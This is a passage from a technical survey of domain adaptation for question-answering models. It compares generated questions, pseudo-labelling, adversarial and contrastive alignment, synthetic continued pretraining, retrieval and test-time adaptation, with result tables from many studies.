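The generated question-answer pairs can contain errors even when they are fluent. From an abstract about colorectal cancer, the network generated a question about what K20 expression is restricted to, with the correct answer, "gastrointestinal epithelia". It also generated a question about the 95% confidence range "of the mutation analysis", but the range in the abstract is for the specificity of K20 expression. A question-answering model can still learn from that pair to pick out a range when a question requires one.

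### Results on the four target datasets

For each target, Shakeri and colleagues sampled 100,000 unlabelled passages and kept about 500,000 question-answer pairs. The table shows results for the smaller BERT trained on SQuAD alone and on SQuAD plus the QAGen2S pairs.

| Target | SQuAD only (EM/F1) | With generated pairs (EM/F1) | Target-trained reference (EM/F1) | F1 gain | Share of F1 gap closed |
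|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.7/58.9 | 52.0/65.7 | 66.5/78.6 | +6.8 | 34% |
| NewsQA | 39.5/56.4 | 43.6/59.8 | 51.1/66.7 | +3.4 | 33% |
| BioASQ | 44.4/56.1 | 48.4/58.3 | none | +2.3 | – |
| DuoRC | 28.9/34.9 | 30.1/36.1 | 27.4/33.3 | +1.1 | – |

Generated questions closed about a third of the gap on NewsQA and Natural Questions, the two datasets where that share is meaningful. Nishida's multi-task model closed 13% of the gap on NewsQA and widened it on Natural Questions. On BioASQ, by contrast, training on PubMed text raised F1 by 4.2 points, nearly twice the gain from generated questions. However, the model trained on generated questions started from a better baseline, and both methods ended at about 58.

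On DuoRC, a reader trained only on generated questions scored 35.8, compared with 33.3 for one trained on DuoRC's 39,144 human-written pairs. But the SQuAD model also beat the DuoRC-trained reader without any adaptation, as Nishida and colleagues had found too, and the generated questions improved on the SQuAD model's score by only a point.

Generating the question before the answer mattered most on biomedical text. QAGen2S, which generates the question first, was the only generator that improved F1 on BioASQ. The three-network pipeline, which picks answer spans first, scored 50.4, almost 6 points worse than no adaptation, and a one-network version that wrote the answer first scored 54.9. The researchers think that spans chosen without a question often contain stray words or only part of an answer.

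QAGen2S pairs also help a stronger reader, but less. RoBERTa-large gained 3.4 F1 points on Natural Questions, half as much as the smaller BERT did.

### Gains from passages of the wrong domain

The multi-task experiments lacked a control in which the extra text came from an unrelated domain. Shakeri and colleagues ran that control for generated questions by testing each adapted reader on every dataset. The table shows the change in F1 relative to training on SQuAD alone.

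| Source of the passages | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ | DuoRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions pages | +6.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | +1.3 | +3.4 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| PubMed abstracts | +2.8 | +1.9 | +2.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| IMDb film plots | +4.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| All four | +7.8 | +4.4 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +2.7 |

Passages from the target domain were the best single source, or within a tenth of a point of it, for every target. But film plots improved answers about news almost as much as news articles did, and they also produced half of the gain on BioASQ. Even SQuAD scores rose. Much of the benefit of generated questions therefore comes from extra practice at question answering in general, on more varied text than one dataset offers.

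The gain specific to the target is the difference between adapting on its own passages and adapting on passages from elsewhere. On Natural Questions, target passages gave 2.6 points more than film plots and 5.5 more than news. The Natural Questions pages are full of HTML tags, which were absent from the reader's SQuAD training data, so format may explain the large difference. On DuoRC, target passages gave no advantage.

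The generator was trained only on SQuAD, so it wrote SQuAD-style questions about every kind of text. The method replaces the source's $p(c)$ with the target's but keeps the source's $p(q\mid c)$, so its gains should be small where the real questions differ most from SQuAD's.

### Choosing which generated questions to keep

Filtering by likelihood improved F1 on Natural Questions from 62.6 to 65.7 but lowered it on BioASQ from 59.3 to 58.3. Round-trip filtering did about as well as likelihood filtering, scoring a point higher on NewsQA and within half a point on the other three datasets. It takes more computation because another reader has to answer every generated question.

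Both filters have the same weakness, which is that they prefer questions that a source-trained network finds easy. A difficult question that the network cannot answer yet may be the most useful one to train on. *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (QVE for short) addresses this by training a separate network to estimate how much each generated pair would help. The estimator gives pair $l$ a value $v_l$ between 0 and 1, and the program includes the pair in a trial batch with that probability. A selection $s$, with $s_l=1$ for included pairs, therefore has probability

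$$\pi(s)=\prod_l v_l^{\,s_l}(1-v_l)^{1-s_l}.$$

The program fine-tunes a copy of the reader on the selected pairs and measures the change in exact match, $r$, on 1,000 labelled target questions. It then updates the estimator along $r\,\nabla\log\pi(s)$ and resets the reader. If two pairs have values 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of selecting only the first is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. If the reader improves after training on that pair, the update raises the first value and lowers the second, and if the reader gets worse, it does the reverse. Training repeats this for 2,000 batches of 80 pairs.

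The method needs 1,000 answers, so it belongs to the few-labels setting. Its results are still informative about the ordinary filters, because every row below "SQuAD only" uses the same 1,000 answers.

| F1 after training on | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| SQuAD and 1,000 target answers | 59.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
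| The same plus all generated pairs | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| … with round-trip filtering | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| … with likelihood filtering | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
| … with value estimation | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| All labelled target data | 64.6 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 |

On three of the four datasets, 1,000 real answers improved performance more than the generated data added afterwards. The standard filters made little difference and sometimes hurt performance. The value estimator raised scores on all four datasets, by about one point on three of them and by 4.6 points on TriviaQA.

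Three annotators also judged 200 generated questions. Of those they considered both sound and non-trivial, round-trip filtering kept 47.5%, the likelihood score 51.7% and the value estimator 59.3%. A team that filters by confidence should therefore expect to lose about half of its sound, non-trivial questions. The two standard filters, round-trip and likelihood, also kept "What is a lot of the song about?", which nearly repeats the words of the sentence that answers it.

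### Real outputs with generated inputs

Each generated training example pairs real data with a model's output, and it matters which side of the pair is real. Kulshreshtha, Belfer and colleagues (2021), in *Back-Training excels Self-Training at Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Question Generation*, compared self-training, where the input is real and the model predicts the output, with back-training, where the output is real and another model generates the input.

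Self-training and back-training were both tested on a retriever, which takes a question and returns the passage that answers it. Self-training takes a real question from the target domain, has the retriever find a passage, and trains the retriever to return that passage again. If the passage is wrong, the retriever is trained to repeat its mistake. Back-training takes a real passage from the target domain and has a question generator write a question about it. The question may be clumsy, but the passage is one the retriever should return for it.

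The source dataset was Natural Questions, and the targets were PubMedQA and a machine-learning dataset built for the study. The table shows how often the retriever ranked the right passage in its top 20 out of 11,000 candidates.

| | Machine learning | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.1% | 56.8% |
| Self-training | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| Back-training | 77.7% | 79.8% |

Self-training did worse because it overfit, as the loss curves show: it reached a lower training loss than back-training but a higher test loss. The model also already assigned high probability to the self-training pairs, so it could learn little from them. A second round of back-training added another 2.1 points on the machine-learning questions, while a second round of self-training added 0.3.

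The team also back-trained the question generator. Its training outputs are real questions that people had typed into a search engine or used as paper titles, and the retriever supplies a matching passage for each. This requires questions as well as passages from the target domain, but they don't have to be paired. For one abstract on whether paying pregnant women to stop smoking is cost-effective, the unadapted generator asked "When do we stop smoking in pregnancy?" The back-trained one asked whether there is a financial incentive to stop, which is closer to the subject. In a sample of 50, three experts judged 88% of the back-trained generator's questions about machine learning to be answerable from the passage, against 68% without adaptation.

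None of these experiments involved selecting spans. In extractive question answering the output is the span, so picking a span and then generating its question looks like back-training. Shakeri's results show that this order does badly, most likely because a network chose the span. The passage in a retrieval pair is text that a person wrote, but a span becomes an answer only when a person decides that it answers a question. Without target answers, the spans are a model's guesses, so the advantage of back-training probably carries over only in part.

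### Learning from the model's own answers

When real target questions are available, a model trained on the source domain can learn from its own answers to them, called pseudo-labels. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) used pseudo-labels in a method called CASe, described in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Reading Comprehension*. CASe generates new labels at the start of each of its four rounds and discards the old ones.

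To decide which labels to trust, the method takes the 20 spans with the highest sums of start and end scores and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p^g=\max_{(i,j)\in U}\;\frac{e^{\,g^s_i+g^e_j}}{\sum_{(k,l)\in U}e^{\,g^s_k+g^e_l}},$$

where $g^s_i$ and $g^e_j$ are the scores for starting at token $i$ and ending at token $j$, and $U$ is the set of 20 spans. It keeps the pair if $p^g$ is at least 0.4. With only three candidates, scored 9, 8 and 5 for illustration, the best span would get a probability of 0.72. Taking probabilities over a whole passage would spread them too thinly for a threshold to work. One drawback is that the formula depends only on the differences between candidates, so a reader can be confident about a span that merely beats 19 worse ones.

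The threshold does not stop wrong labels from reinforcing themselves. The training loss for a pseudo-label is $-\log p$ of the span the model already prefers, so minimizing it raises that span's score whether or not the span is right. For example, NewsQA's reference answer to the question about where Vernor Forrest was killed is longer than "Atlanta". If a SQuAD-trained reader gives "Atlanta" a probability of 0.6, the pair passes the filter, and training makes that probability higher in the next round. The error comes from a pattern learned on the source domain, and the reader usually gives high probability to answers that fit such patterns. Kulshreshtha and colleagues give this confirmation bias as a reason to prefer back-training.

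After each of the first three rounds of pseudo-labels, CASe also trains on both domains against a domain classifier, which takes the network's vectors and its start and end scores as input. Most of the improvement comes from the pseudo-labels. Across four pairs of datasets, removing the classifier lowered exact match by 0.2 to 1.7 points, while removing the pseudo-labels lowered it by 5 to 49 points and, in three of the four pairs, left the model slightly worse than no adaptation.

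The published scores are very high. Adaptation raised the SQuAD-trained reader's F1 on NewsQA from 57.4 to 68.2, above the 67.4 of a reader trained on NewsQA's labels. A reader trained on fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN articles went from 24.3 to 87.7 on SQuAD, also slightly above a reader trained on SQuAD's labels. It is hard to see how a reader that got one answer in five exactly right could label data as well as SQuAD's annotators did. The study also reports inconsistent exact-match scores for this pair, 66.5 in the ablation and 79.9 in the main results.

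Yue and colleagues later reran CASe from SQuAD to NewsQA, and it raised F1 from 56.1 to 59.7, a third of the gain first published. They used a slightly different version of NewsQA, but this seems unlikely to explain the 7-point difference between the gains. The rerun is the better guide to what a new user would get.

Adaptation with pseudo-labels also lowers accuracy on the source domain. After CASe adapted a NewsQA reader to DROP, the reader's exact match on NewsQA fell from 52 to about 40.

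### Making the two domains indistinguishable

Alignment methods need questions as well as passages from the target domain, so a team with only passages has to generate the questions first. AdaMRC, the method of Wang and colleagues, marks names and other entities in target passages as possible answers and generates a question for each. A domain classifier receives the encoder's output for passage and question, and predicts which domain they came from. The overall loss, with each term a cross-entropy, is

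$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}.$$

The classifier learns to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}$ while the encoder learns to maximize it. A gradient-reversal layer allows both updates in one step by leaving the vectors unchanged in the forward pass and flipping the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. With an even mix of domains, a classifier that can only guess has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The weight $\lambda$ grows from 0 to 1 during training.

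Wang and colleagues trained AdaMRC's answer layer only on source data because the generated questions were poor. One asked how many people fled "to Sudan" when the article said they had fled from it. SynNet, an earlier method that trained the answer layer directly on its generated pairs, lowered a pre-BERT reader's F1 on NewsQA by 3.2 points, while AdaMRC raised it by 1.4. A year later, with a pretrained generator, training directly on the generated pairs was the more effective of the two approaches.

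With BERT as the reader, AdaMRC's gain shrank to 0.6 EM and 0.5 F1 points. The researchers think pretraining had already made BERT's vectors fairly similar across domains. Similar vectors also don't guarantee correct answers. With the older reader, the method reduced the measured divergence between the two domains' vectors from 0.433 to 0.278, but F1 rose by only 1.4 points. The classifier tests whether the two domains' vectors overlap, not whether target answers are in the same region as source answers.

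Contrastive losses try to fix that by treating answer tokens and all other tokens as separate classes. CAQA, from Yue, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Contrastive Domain Adaptation for Question Answering using Limited Text Corpora*, uses target passages with generated questions. QADA, the 2022 method of Yue and colleagues, uses real target questions with pseudo-labels. QADA's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\big[D(A_s,A_t)+D(N_s,N_t)-D(A,N)\big],$$

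where $A$ stands for answer tokens and $N$ for the rest, with subscripts for source and target. Minimising it brings source answers close to target answers, does the same for the other tokens, and pushes answers away from everything else. The distance $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$D(X,Y)=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma},$$

with bars for averages over all pairs. For one point in each set, $D$ is 0 if the points coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart.

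CAQA has the same aim, but its printed formula sums the kernel values $k$ within each class. These values are largest for identical vectors, so minimising the formula as printed would push answer vectors apart. Reimplementations should use the distance form.

In 2021, Yue and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from that of the generated questions. They limited the data to 10,000 target passages, with at most five questions each.

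| F1 | SQuAD only | With generated questions | With the contrastive loss too |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Natural Questions | 59.4 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| SearchQA | 27.9 | 39.4 | 42.9 |

The contrastive loss added 2.0 points on Natural Questions and 3.5 on SearchQA. On HotpotQA it lowered the score by half a point, although another of the paper's comparisons shows a gain of 0.7. Without the loss, using 50,000 passages instead of 10,000 raised the Natural Questions score to 62.7. The loss therefore helped about as much as five times the text, which is useful to a team that has no more manuals to generate questions from.

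Other generators performed poorly with small corpora. Shakeri's one-pass generator gave a score of 63.1 on Natural Questions with 100,000 passages, but only 57.8 with 10,000, which was below the unadapted reader's score. CAQA's own generator, two T5 models fine-tuned on SQuAD, produced questions that almost all began with "What", "When" or "Who". Its answers averaged fewer than three words, compared with 4.35 in Natural Questions, possibly in part because the likelihood filter prefers short answers.

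Besides using a contrastive loss, QADA adds noise to the training data. It replaces some question words with random mixtures of the word and its synonyms, and blanks out a stretch of the passage inside the network so that the model cannot rely on one part of it. Adapted from SQuAD, it reached an F1 of 61.8 on NewsQA, 65.0 on Natural Questions and 48.8 on SearchQA. Removing the contrastive loss lowered these scores by 1.2, 3.2 and 9.3 points. The published gain on Natural Questions is 11.3 points over a baseline of 53.7, but CAQA's baseline was 59.4 for the same kind of reader. CAQA gains 8.9 points over the lower baseline and 3.3 over its own.

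### The same transfer with every method

Most of these studies include the SQuAD to NewsQA pair. All the rows below use the smaller BERT, and each gain is relative to that study's own baseline.

| Method | Target data | Baseline (EM/F1) | Adapted (EM/F1) | Gain (EM/F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task word prediction | passages | 35.2/50.7 | 35.9/51.4 | +0.7/+0.7 |
| AdaMRC | passages | 42.0/58.7 | 42.6/59.3 | +0.6/+0.5 |
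| QAGen2S questions | passages | 39.5/56.4 | 43.6/59.8 | +4.1/+3.4 |
| CASe, original | passages and questions | 40.0/57.4 | 52.7/68.2 | +12.7/+10.7 |
| CASe, rerun | passages and questions | 39.2/56.1 | 43.4/59.7 | +4.3/+3.5 |
| QADA | passages and questions | 39.2/56.1 | 45.6/61.8 | +6.5/+5.7 |

The baselines range over 8 F1 points, more than most methods gained, even though the models should be nearly the same. Versions of NewsQA and training settings differ between studies. Comparing adapted scores from different papers can therefore credit a method with an advantage that existed before adaptation.

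AdaMRC and multi-task word prediction perform about equally well. Exact match on a test set this size has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so neither gain is clearly different from zero. Word prediction probably takes less compute, since it needs no question generator or domain classifier, though neither study includes a timing comparison. A team with only passages has little reason to prefer adversarial alignment. Purely adversarial training did worse, lowering F1 on NewsQA by 1.9 points in the rerun by Yue and colleagues.

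Generated questions gained about five times as much as either, from the same kind of target data. Real target questions added little in the CASe rerun, which matched QAGen2S almost exactly, and about 2 F1 points in QADA. QAGen2S had 500,000 training pairs, so the comparison does not show how much one real question helps compared with one generated question.

### Large language models as question writers

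A generator fine-tuned on SQuAD produces questions like SQuAD's. Large language models can write questions when prompted, without fine-tuning, and recent work uses them instead. The model being adapted is usually a smaller generative one. *Adapting Small Language Models to Low-Resource Domains* (2025), a typical example, uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Phi model to write Hindi question-answer pairs about tourism, and trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them, with and without general data mixed in. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated pairs from German statutes, filtered them automatically, and report significant gains on German legal questions.

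The amount of source text can be modest. *It's All Training* (2026) started from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text and generated 460 million tokens of exercises, including multiple-choice and free-form questions. Training on these exercises more than doubled the scores that a judge model gave a 600-million-parameter model. A model that small starts with little knowledge of telecommunications, so the same data would probably help a larger one less.

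Easy questions remain a problem, and asking for hard ones does not solve it. Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, searched for questions that expose what the smaller model gets wrong. Their method repeats a loop for each question about a document:

1. A strong model and the smaller model both answer the question with the document in front of them.
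2. The strong model compares the answers and describes where the smaller one falls short.
3. It writes an instruction for making the question more revealing, and revises the question accordingly.

The smaller model, Llama 3 8B, then trains on the final questions with the strong model's answers. The tests were 491 questions on three commercial contracts from LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark. The table gives the average accuracy over the three.

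| Extra training data | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5 |
| Paraphrases of the contracts | 149,000 | 71.9 |
| Facts turned into instructions and responses | 159,000 | 75.0 |
| Questions from a strong model told to make them challenging | 147,000 | 75.8 |
| Text built around entities and their relations | 6.7 million | 79.6 |
| Questions refined against the smaller model | 96,000 | 82.7 |

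Training on the refined questions raised accuracy by 13.2 points, about twice the gain from questions that the strong model wrote when simply told to be challenging, and accuracy rose with the number of refinement rounds. The difference between the two methods is roughly 34 test questions, which is unlikely to be chance. The lead over the entity-based text is only about 15 test questions, though that method used 70 times as many tokens. As in the value-estimation experiments, the useful questions are ones the model cannot answer yet, and finding them requires measuring the model being trained, though here the measurement needs no labelled answers.

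The loop needs a strong model that understands the domain. It searches for questions on which the two models disagree and uses the strong model's answer as the label. If the strong model misreads a clause that the smaller one reads correctly, the loop will favour that question and train the smaller model on the error. Ordinary question generation has this weakness too, but the search for disagreement concentrates on cases where one of the two models is wrong.

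A generator can also write questions that fit the passage but are of the wrong kind. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that 86% of a sample from Natural Questions asked for descriptions, such as who or what something is, compared with 39% of real questions about machine learning. Even after back-training, their generator wrote a descriptive question for about half of the passages whose real question asked "why". That generator was a BART model from 2021. A current model would follow an instruction to ask "why", but someone would still have to know that users ask "why" questions, which the passages do not show. Similarly, in Dua's BioASQ experiment, the team could get the best mix of answer types only by copying it from labelled target data.

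Shin and Kim found that fine-tuning on machine-written questions can also lower scores on domain benchmarks. The risk may be smaller for extractive question answering. The large model that labelled training data for the computational linguistics span selector only had to mark text in the passage, which gave it less room to invent content than writing an answer would.

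## Storing the target text in the model or reading it when the question arrives

The methods so far use target text to prepare a model in advance, and most of the tests then supply the right passage with each question. An organisation with a collection of manuals doesn't have the right passage already picked out for each question. It can train the model on the manuals and have it answer from memory, which is called closed-book question answering. It can also leave the weights unchanged and use a search component to add relevant extracts to the prompt, or combine the two.

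A closed-book model estimates $p(a\mid q)$, so its weights must hold the facts as well as the domain's vocabulary and style. A model with retrieval estimates $p(a\mid c,q)$ for a retrieved passage $c$, so it needs only enough command of the language to read the facts in the prompt. The hypothesis of Nishida and colleagues is about that reading ability. A closed-book test cannot isolate it, because a wrong answer can mean either that the model misunderstood the question or that it never learned the fact.

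### Why a small corpus is hard to memorise

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. They list eight earlier projects of this kind, the smallest of which used 14.9 billion tokens. They tested the model on 4,609 four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and added each article's title and author so that the questions made sense without the text. GPT-4 answered 51.3% correctly from memory and 86.1% with the article in the prompt, so even a large model did not already know most of this material.

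Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% from memory. Plain continued pretraining on the articles lowered its score, although the team had tuned both the number of passes and the share of general text mixed in. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the articles cover a narrower range of language than the original pretraining data, so heavy training on them may damage the model's general English, another case of forgetting. The other is that a small corpus states each fact in only one or two wordings, and a language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?", a failure known as the reversal curse.

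Paraphrasing the articles should help if the problem is a shortage of wordings, but it raised accuracy slowly. The team had GPT-4 paraphrase them repeatedly with three prompts and stopped at 38 million tokens. A paraphrase changes a sentence's words but usually keeps the same facts side by side in the same order.

### Writing a larger corpus from the links between entities

Their alternative, EntiGraph, varies which facts appear together:

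1. GPT-4 Turbo reads an article and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. A program picks two or three of these entities, and GPT-4 Turbo writes about how they relate to each other in that article, with the article in its prompt.
3. The program repeats this for many pairs and triplets.
4. Llama 3 8B trains on the resulting text by ordinary next-word prediction, in two passes, with general web text mixed in.

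An article with 30 entities has 435 entity pairs and 4,060 triplets, so the method can generate thousands of different texts about the same few pages. It expanded the 1.3 million tokens to 455 million.

None of this adds information to the articles, so it is not obvious why it should help. The team explains it with a simplified model of memorisation. Suppose there are $V$ entities, and the articles state a link from any one entity to any other with probability $p=\lambda/V$. A model that only memorises knows exactly the links it has read. Each generated text picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, the text states the connection outright, and the model learns it. As the amount of generated text grows, the share of pairs that the model knows rises from $p$ towards

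$$p+(1-\rho)^2,\qquad \rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest solution of the second equation. It is roughly the chance that the chains starting from an entity soon run out.

With 1,000 entities and $\lambda=2$ (invented values), the articles contain 0.2% of the possible links, $\rho$ is about 0.20, and generated text can raise the share to about 64%. More text cannot raise it further, because no chain in the articles connects the remaining pairs. The model also predicts that the curve rises quickly at first, then in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, and finally levels off. The measured accuracy fits this shape up to 455 million tokens, where it has not yet levelled off.

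### Closed-book and open-book results

The open-book scores for the two Llama models come from a search pipeline tuned separately for each model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the whole article in the prompt, so their open-book scores measure what a stronger reader can do with perfect search.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Open-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after training on 455 million generated tokens | 56.2 | 62.6 |
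| GPT-3.5 | 44.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | 51.3 | 86.1 |

Training on the generated text raised closed-book accuracy by 16.7 points, four-fifths of the 20.9 points that retrieval added without this training. Combining the two was only 2.3 points better than retrieval alone. Retrieval returned an extract from the right article for 99.6% of questions, which is easy because every question names its article. It may still have missed the right paragraph, since the articles average about 5,000 tokens.

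GPT-4's lead of 25.7 points over Llama with retrieval therefore comes mostly from better reading and reasoning, with some help from seeing whole articles. Storing the articles in Llama's weights closed only about a tenth of that gap, even though Llama had in effect been trained on them hundreds of times.

GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so its texts might have taught the smaller model general skills as well as the contents of the articles. Yang (2026) tested this in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the work, by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the writer, which is about as capable as the model in training. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo's texts at every corpus size but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it passed GPT-4's closed-book score. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the varied text, though a better writer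 gives a higher score for the same number of tokens.

In the dissertation, the researchers also checked whether the generated text was true by labelling 150 sentences from the 455-million-token corpus. They judged 53% to be subjective, and the articles supported 94% of the rest. The articles are fairly simple stories and journalism, and Yang expects more fabrication with harder material, such as research papers.

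On a smaller and more technical corpus, the transcripts of 15 Coursera lectures (124,000 tokens), training on 32 million generated tokens raised exam accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9%. This gain is a third of the one on QuALITY, but the questions are harder and some have several correct options.

The entity graph may not be essential. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with seven fixed prompts for explaining a text's key concepts, drawing out its implications, staging a discussion of it, teaching it to a class and so on. With the same number of training tokens, this matched or beat EntiGraph and several other elaborate methods on QuALITY and two other datasets. So the generated texts seem to need enough variety, however it is produced.

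Tang and colleagues also tested the method on SQuAD, with the passages removed. They had Qwen2.5-7B write its own training texts from 200 passages. The model answered 58.2% of 974 questions correctly with five generated texts per passage, and 70.7% with 27. They used up to 3,200 texts per passage, about 4,000 times the length of the originals. Qwen was almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, so a company's private manuals would probably need at least as much repetition. Tang and colleagues present the method as a complement to retrieval, not a replacement.

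### Where retrieval wins and where it only ties

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports the result most favourable to storing text in the model's weights. A model proposes ways to study a document, such as building a timeline or quizzing itself, and then writes training text in each of those ways. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of this text and compared it with the original model reading the correct document. The benchmarks were SimpleWikiQA, which has 3,449 obscure trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which has questions about companies' financial filings.

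| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no document | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Trained on the documents themselves | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Trained on study texts | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Trained on study texts written for the type of test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| No training, correct document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

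Storing the target text in the model tied with reading it at question time on trivia, but scored 18 points lower on finance. The tie depends as much on the reader as on the training, because Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6 on the same trivia with the same documents. However, the last row assumes perfect search, and a real search component would sometimes return the wrong document.

The stored facts also interfered with each other. The trivia documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the team added 4 and then 16 times as many other Wikipedia documents to the training set, trivia accuracy fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more general text, which took up to 200,000 training steps. Adding a document to a search index takes seconds, although a larger index also contains more passages that only look relevant.

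Retrieval's advantage over training on the target text is much larger when that training is plain next-word prediction. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote over 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question requires combining several facts.

| Accuracy on 2024 events | Unchanged | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on labelled questions |
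|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Guessing would give 25%, so the unchanged models knew almost nothing about these events. Continued pretraining added 4 to 7 points, and retrieval added 38 to 43. The labelled column can't be compared fairly with either, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions from the same extracts that GPT-4 used for the test questions, and some probably ask about the same facts.

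The setup also disadvantaged continued pretraining. The team trained only a LoRA correction, at a low learning rate, on a small corpus without any rewriting, the case that failed on QuALITY. They also cut training sequences to 300 tokens, although they divided the event articles into extracts of 1,000. If the cut applied to those extracts, the model never saw most of the text. But a shortage of text cannot explain their result on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions. There they trained on 17 million sentences, and Mistral's accuracy, averaged over seven subjects, rose from 35.1% to 36.3%. Retrieval from the same sentences raised it to 61.4%.

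Much of that science must already have been in the models' pretraining data, which raises the question of why retrieval helped so much. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them a search index of either new text or text from their own training. Retrieving the training text gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the text in the prompt, even if the model has already trained on it. An organisation that trains a model on its manuals should keep the search index too.

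Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller, less-trained models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger, better-trained ones. A plausible explanation is that a retrieved passage leads a weak model to assign more probability to anything on the passage's topic, including the wrong options, while a strong model can identify which option the passage supports. These models were trained on general web text, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference target-domain training could make up.

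Across these comparisons, training on unlabelled text never clearly beat having the right text in the prompt. The closest exception is the Hitachi test, where the model trained on the JP1 manuals had a small lead over the unadapted model with retrieval. Searching is harder there than when the question names its article, because a customer's description of a fault may share few words with the manual page that explains it.

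In that situation, domain training can take less compute if it is applied to a different model. Some systems use a language model to rewrite the user's question into a better search query, and *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) applies continued pretraining to that model instead of the one that answers. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 42.8% to 48.9%, and scores on two others rose by 1.3 points each. Adding labelled training raised accuracy on the first dataset to 62.2%, so here too the labels helped more than the unlabelled text.

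### Training on the retrieved passages before answering

Test-time adaptation combines the two approaches for each question separately. The model takes a few training steps on the material that arrived with the question, answers, and then returns to its original weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call their version TTARAG. For a question $q$ it works as follows:

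1. The search component returns passages $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and the program drops any that are very short.
2. The program cuts each passage at its first punctuation mark, or in the middle if there is none.
3. The model trains to predict the second part of each passage from the first part and the question.
4. The updated model answers with the passages in its prompt.
5. The program restores the original weights before the next question.

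The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P\big(p_i^{\text{second}}\mid p_i^{\text{first}},q;\theta\big),$$

with $\theta$ the model's weights. In the invented passage "In patients taking warfarin, eating more vitamin K weakens the drug's effect", the model sees the words up to the comma and trains on the rest. The experiments used three such pairs per question. Because the weights reset every time, the model cannot forget anything permanently, but it cannot accumulate knowledge of the domain either.

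The tests were BioASQ (500 questions), PubMedQA (1,000) and CRAG (2,706 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general topics, with web pages to search). Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary retrieval first, then with TTARAG.

| Model | CRAG | BioASQ | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 → 31.9 | 55.6 → 75.0 | 46.6 → 57.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 → 30.5 | 54.1 → 71.8 | 47.6 → 54.0 |
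| ChatGLM-3-6B | 22.0 → 25.7 | 51.4 → 58.4 | 19.8 → 44.8 |

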